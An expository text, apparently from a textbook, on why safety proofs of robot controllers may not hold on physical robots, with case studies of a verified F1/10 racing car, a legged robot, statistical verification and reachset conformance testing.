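Every proof so far concerns a model, and applies to a physical robot only if the robot never does anything the model rules out. On a wet floor, the robot can slip further off course than the disturbance bound allows, and a sensor can return a reading outside its error bound. The computer can send a command late, or the tracking controller can follow its path less closely than engineers assumed.

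Small departures from a proof's assumptions can quickly use up its margin. Suppose the small robot's computer switches from L to F a tenth of a second late. The robot moves left at 0.5 m/s during L, so it ends up 0.05 m too far left, half the error the proof allows for a whole primitive.

Amir and colleagues confirmed in TurtleBot trials that policies rejected by verification fail on a real robot. Engineers have to run controllers that passed verification to find out whether a proof holds on the robot.

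### Verified controllers on a racing car

*Case Study* (Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues, 2020) verified neural controllers for the F1/10, a racing car a tenth of full size, and then tested them on the car. The car follows a hallway with right-angled turns at constant throttle, reaching about 2.4 m/s. Ten times a second, a network receives 21 lidar distances and returns a steering angle between −15° and 15°. It can choose any angle in that range instead of choosing among motion primitives, but its proof depends on the same kinds of assumption.

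The model has two parts. The first describes the car's motion by its position, speed and heading. Ivanov and colleagues set the slip angle, the angle between the car's heading and its direction of travel, to zero, because most verification tools could not handle its formula. The second part predicts the lidar readings from the hallway's walls. If a wall is at distance d, a ray at angle φ from the wall's perpendicular has length

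> d / cos φ.

This formula makes it hard to bound the length of rays that run nearly along a wall. With a wall 1 m away, turning the car by 1° changes the length of a ray 70° from the perpendicular by about 15 cm, but that of a perpendicular ray by less than a millimetre. Near a corner, a ray may also hit either of two walls, so the proof has to cover both cases.

Ivanov and colleagues set out to prove that the car stays at least 0.3 m from the walls for seven seconds, long enough to take one turn. The car could start anywhere in a strip 20 cm wide, which they divided into slices of 0.5 cm, or thinner when a proof failed. They trained 12 controllers with two reinforcement learning algorithms, DDPG and TD3, and verified ten. Verifying a slice took 1.1 to 6.4 hours on average, so a complete proof needed roughly 2 to 19 days of processor time, although the slices could be verified in parallel.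 The network accounted for at most a fifth of that time, and the car and lidar models for the rest.

The car's lidar has 1,081 rays, but the calculation became impractical with far fewer. With 41 rays, the tool finished 98 of 100 slices for one small network. With 61, it verified neither of the two networks tested.

Ivanov and colleagues then drove the real car in a hallway of the same dimensions. They made ten runs with each 21-ray controller with most of the hallway's reflective surfaces covered, then ten more with each with the surfaces uncovered. The table shows the total number of runs without a crash.

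| Controllers | Reflective surfaces covered | Original hallway |
|---|---|---|
| Six verified, trained with TD3 | 55 of 60 | 50 of 60 |
| Four verified, trained with DDPG | 35 of 40 | 14 of 40 |
| All ten verified | 90 of 100 | 64 of 100 |
| Two not verified | 19 of 20 | 8 of 20 |

The verified controllers crashed in 10 per cent of runs under good conditions and in 36 per cent in the original hallway, where one controller crashed in all ten of its runs. These figures may understate how often the car violated the proved property, because a run counted as safe even if the car came within 0.3 m of a wall, as long as it did not hit it.

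When few rays were reflected away, the controllers that Ivanov and colleagues verified usually drove safely, but the two unverified controllers did just as well. The experiment therefore does not show that passing verification made a difference, although the paper concludes that verification correlates strongly with safe driving in those conditions. How hard a controller was to verify may be more informative. In the original hallway, the seven controllers that they verified with 0.5 cm slices completed 52 of 70 runs, while the three that needed 0.2 cm slices completed 12 of 30.

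### Missing walls

The crashes came from faulty lidar readings. When a shiny surface reflects a ray away from the sensor, the lidar reads as if there were no obstacle in that direction. More than 90 per cent of the rays that returned normally gave readings within 5 cm of the model's prediction. Ivanov and colleagues attribute the crashes in the covered hallway to the remaining lidar faults.

They tested this explanation by removing five random rays near the turn in simulation. The results for four verified controllers resembled those on the real car:

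| Controller | Safe in simulation with missing rays | Safe on the real car, original hallway |
|---|---|---|
| DDPG, 64 neurons per layer | 24% | 0 of 10 |
| DDPG, 128 neurons per layer | 51% | 4 of 10 |
| TD3, 64 neurons per layer | 75% | 9 of 10 |
| TD3, 128 neurons per layer | 83% | 9 of 10 |

Widening the sensing bound would not solve the problem. A missing ray can turn a distance of 1 m into the maximum reading of 5 m, and a 4 m bound on every ray would allow almost any set of readings. A more precise assumption is that up to five rays may be missing at once, but there are 20,349 ways to choose five rays out of 21, and the proof would have to cover them all at each scan. Ivanov and colleagues also tried and failed to train a controller that tolerates such faults.

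A run-time filter that used the same lidar would not prevent these crashes, because it would treat the undetected wall as free space.

### A legged robot close to its disturbance bound

Borquez, Peng and Bansal (2026), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Hybrid Systems*, tested how well a worst-case plan works when disturbances approach the assumed limit. A hybrid system moves continuously but also switches between modes. Their four-legged robot has four modes: normal walking, climbing, crawling and a faster gait for slippery ground. A planner picks the mode and the turning and acceleration commands from a precomputed table, and a separate controller moves the legs.

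The table comes from the Hamilton-Jacobi calculation described for sensing errors, except that it also searches for the planner's best commands. Even with only four state variables (position on the floor, heading and forward speed), the grid has 980,000 points, and computing the table took about seven hours. The real robot has 12 motors and far more state variables. Borquez and colleagues represent everything the model omits, including errors by the leg controller, as an unwanted velocity of up to 0.5 m/s, a bound they estimated empirically.

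In simulation, the robot was pushed with increasing strength, in 100 trials per level. Without added disturbances, it never collided. Among the trials in which it reached the goal, it avoided collisions in 99 per cent at 0.2 m/s and 81 per cent at 0.4 m/s. The added disturbance was below the limit of 0.5 m/s, but the leg controller's errors also counted towards that limit, and the total could exceed it. The collisions were shallow, with the robot overlapping an obstacle by 4.8 cm on average at the deepest point. Errors of that size could also come from the grid, whose points are 10 cm apart. At 0.4 m/s, a planner that enforced clearance only over the next 2.5 seconds avoided collisions in 48 per cent of the trials in which it reached the goal.

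Borquez and colleagues ran ten trials on the physical robot with each of two leg controllers, one based on a mechanical model and the other a neural network. They put slippery material on the course, and people pushed and dragged the robot. It reached the goal without a collision in all 20 trials, which supports a collision rate below about 14 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence.

The hardware trials tested the disturbance bound and the leg controllers but hardly tested sensing, because a motion-capture system measured the robot's position and the planner knew where the obstacles were. The trials also show that arriving in time depends on the leg controller. In one pair of runs with the same planner, the robot finished in 17.9 seconds with the neural leg controller and 58.6 seconds with the other. Both runs met the planner's 90-second limit, but the slower one would have missed a 30-second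 limit.

### Guarantees that hold in a simulator

Engineers can also test a controller statistically in a simulator that includes noise, then transfer it to hardware. In *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification*, Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026) alternate between training a policy and testing it on new random scenarios. They add any scenario that produces a violation to the training set. Once a policy passes, they enlarge the region of starting states and train again. They ultimately claim, with 99 per cent confidence, that the probability of a violation is at most 1 per cent. For a single fixed policy, 459 independent scenarios without a violation are enough to support this claim.

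The method was applied to a pole balanced on a cart and to a quadrotor. For the quadrotor, the final region was 224 times as large as the one certified mathematically for a linear controller. In flights of the real quadrotor, the neural policies completed the course both in still air and with a powerful fan blowing at the vehicle, but the certified linear controller failed with the fan on. This failure does not contradict the certificate, which covered only a linear model that ignored disturbances and the rest of the quadrotor's dynamics.

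The neural policies' 1 per cent limit does not apply to the real quadrotor either, because it was based on simulated scenarios. On hardware, Curcio and colleagues compared flight paths and completion times but not how often violations occurred, and they leave a closer link to real-world guarantees for future work. The two policies from the first round of training had passed the statistical test in one simulator, but neither completed the course in a more detailed simulator from the quadrotor's manufacturer. Their verified region was small, so the course may have taken them outside it.

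### Comparing a model with recorded motion

Conformance testing checks directly whether a model allows for everything a physical robot has been seen to do. Engineers run the robot many times and compare each recording with the model's reachable set. *Efficiently Obtaining Reachset Conformance for the Formal Analysis of Robotic Contact Tasks* (2024) defines a test case as a starting state, a starting mode, the inputs, and the measured outputs with their times. If y_m(t) is the measurement at time t in test m, and R_m(t) is the model's reachable set for the same start and inputs, the model passes if

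> y_m(t) is in R_m(t) for every test m and every measured time t.

Researchers call this reachset conformance. For a motion primitive, it means that every recorded run stays inside the funnel at the measured times.

Enormous reachable sets would easily contain every measurement, but very little could be proved from them. *Guarantees for Real Robotic Systems* (2021) therefore looks for the model parameters that make the reachable sets as small as possible while still containing every measurement. Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff (2026), in *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees*, keep the equations of motion fixed and adjust only the sizes of the uncertainty sets. They find these sizes with a linear program, which standard software solves efficiently. Their method can compensate for an inaccurate model by allowing more uncertainty, as in one test where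 the simulated "real" pendulum was 5 per cent longer than the modelled one.

For the small robot, this calculation needs no software. Its model allows an error of at most a × t on each axis after t seconds of a primitive, where a has been 0.1 m/s so far. If a recording of F shows the robot 0.03 m to the left after half a second, a must be at least 0.06 m/s on that axis. The smallest a that passes is the largest ratio of error to elapsed time over all recordings and times.

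Conformance can hold even if the model could not have produced the recorded run. Suppose the small robot is 0.05 m to the left after 0.5 seconds and 0.05 m to the right after 0.6 seconds. Both positions lie inside the funnel, but moving between them requires a sideways speed of 1 m/s, ten times the model's limit. The model therefore fails trace conformance, a stricter requirement under which it must reproduce the whole recording. The weaker requirement is enough for collision avoidance, which depends only on the robot's position at each moment.

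### Why passing is not a proof

If the condition held for every possible run, a safety proof for the model would carry over to the robot. But *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024) states that engineers can check the condition only for a finite number of samples. PARC's sampled errors have the same limitation.

Lützow and colleagues calculate how much a finite set of recordings supports. Let n be the number of recorded runs and d the number of adjustable sizes in the model. On average over possible data sets, the probability that a new run also conforms is at least

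> 1 − d/(n + 1).

Their theorem also gives a lower bound, at a chosen confidence level, on the share of future runs that stay inside the funnel. Suppose engineers record 500 runs of F and fit one error limit for each axis, so that d = 2. They can then be 99 per cent confident that at least 98.6 per cent of future runs will stay inside the funnel at the measured times. If the same holds for L, the chance of being outside a funnel at any measured time during three primitives is at most about 4 per cent.

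As with the sampled bounds on sensing error, new runs must come from the same conditions as the recordings, including the same selector. For example, if engineers always start F from rest when recording, they may miss the extra sliding when the robot switches directly from L to F.

The guarantee also covers only the robot's measurements, not its true state. Lützow and colleagues smoothed the signals recorded from an industrial arm and kept one value every 0.1 seconds. Their guarantee therefore covers these processed signals, which could miss a brief jerk.

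### Learning how often large errors occur

A single error limit treats the largest recorded error as if it could occur at every step. In *Provably Safe Motion Planning Under Unknown Disturbances*, Gracia, Ho and colleagues (2026) instead learn the distribution of errors, so the planner can account for large errors being rare. They use sample runs to calculate an upper bound ε on the Wasserstein distance between the sample distribution and the true distribution of the robot's state. The bound holds with a chosen confidence.

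The planner finds the highest possible collision probability by moving the sample points closest to an obstacle into it until it has used up ε. Suppose there are 1,000 sample positions, the nearest ones are all 0.1 m from an obstacle, and ε is 1 mm. Each point has a thousandth of the probability, so moving one into the obstacle uses 0.1 mm of ε. The planner can move ten points, so the collision probability at that moment is at most 1 per cent. If ε were 2 mm, the limit would be 2 per cent.

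The data do not remove the need for an outer bound on the disturbances. The formula for ε includes the term

> D √(ln(1/β) / (2N)),

where N is the number of sample runs, β is the permitted chance of error for this term, and D is the width of the region that contains all possible errors. Engineers have to know the largest possible disturbance to calculate D, and doubling D requires four times as many samples to keep the term the same.

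Gracia and colleagues used 100 million simulated runs. A physical robot would take more than three years to complete that many at one second per run. The method also assumes linear motion and independent disturbances, and they tested it only in simulation.

Their results show how a loose bound can rule out safe plans. The table gives the share of 100 planning attempts that found a path through a gap within five minutes. The disturbances were the same throughout, and only the method of bounding them changed.

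| Bound on the robot's position | Gap of 0.5 | Gap of 0.3 | Gap of 0.18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the mean and covariance of the errors | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| A ball containing most of the probability | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| The ball, with a check of individual samples where it fails | 100% | 100% | 97% |

The most precise method took 84 seconds on average to find a path through the narrowest gap. For the 0.3 gap, it took 24 seconds, compared with 0.28 seconds for the ball alone.

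### How wide should the bound be?

A wider bound covers more of what can happen to the robot but leaves fewer movements that engineers can prove safe. For the small robot with an exact sensor, the limits are:

| Largest error per primitive on each axis | Collision avoidance | Arrival in the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.133 m | Proved | Proved |
| More than 0.133 m, up to 0.3 m | Proved | Not guaranteed |
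| More than 0.3 m | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |

Arrival fails first because forward errors add up over three primitives, and the goal extends only 0.4 m on either side of x = 3. Collision avoidance lasts longer because the selector chooses F only at y = 0.6 or above, so an error of up to 0.3 m during F leaves the robot at y = 0.3 or higher, clear of the obstacle.

Suppose 499 of 500 recorded runs have errors below 0.1 m, and one reaches 0.15 m on a damp patch of floor. Keeping the bound at 0.1 m would preserve the whole proof but ignore the run that exceeded it, while raising the bound to 0.15 m would include that run but lose the proof that the robot arrives.

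Engineers can avoid this choice by using a different error bound for each part of the property. They can prove collision avoidance for errors up to 0.3 m, twice the largest recorded, and prove arrival only for errors up to 0.133 m. The robot may then miss its goal on the damp patch, but it will not hit the obstacle.
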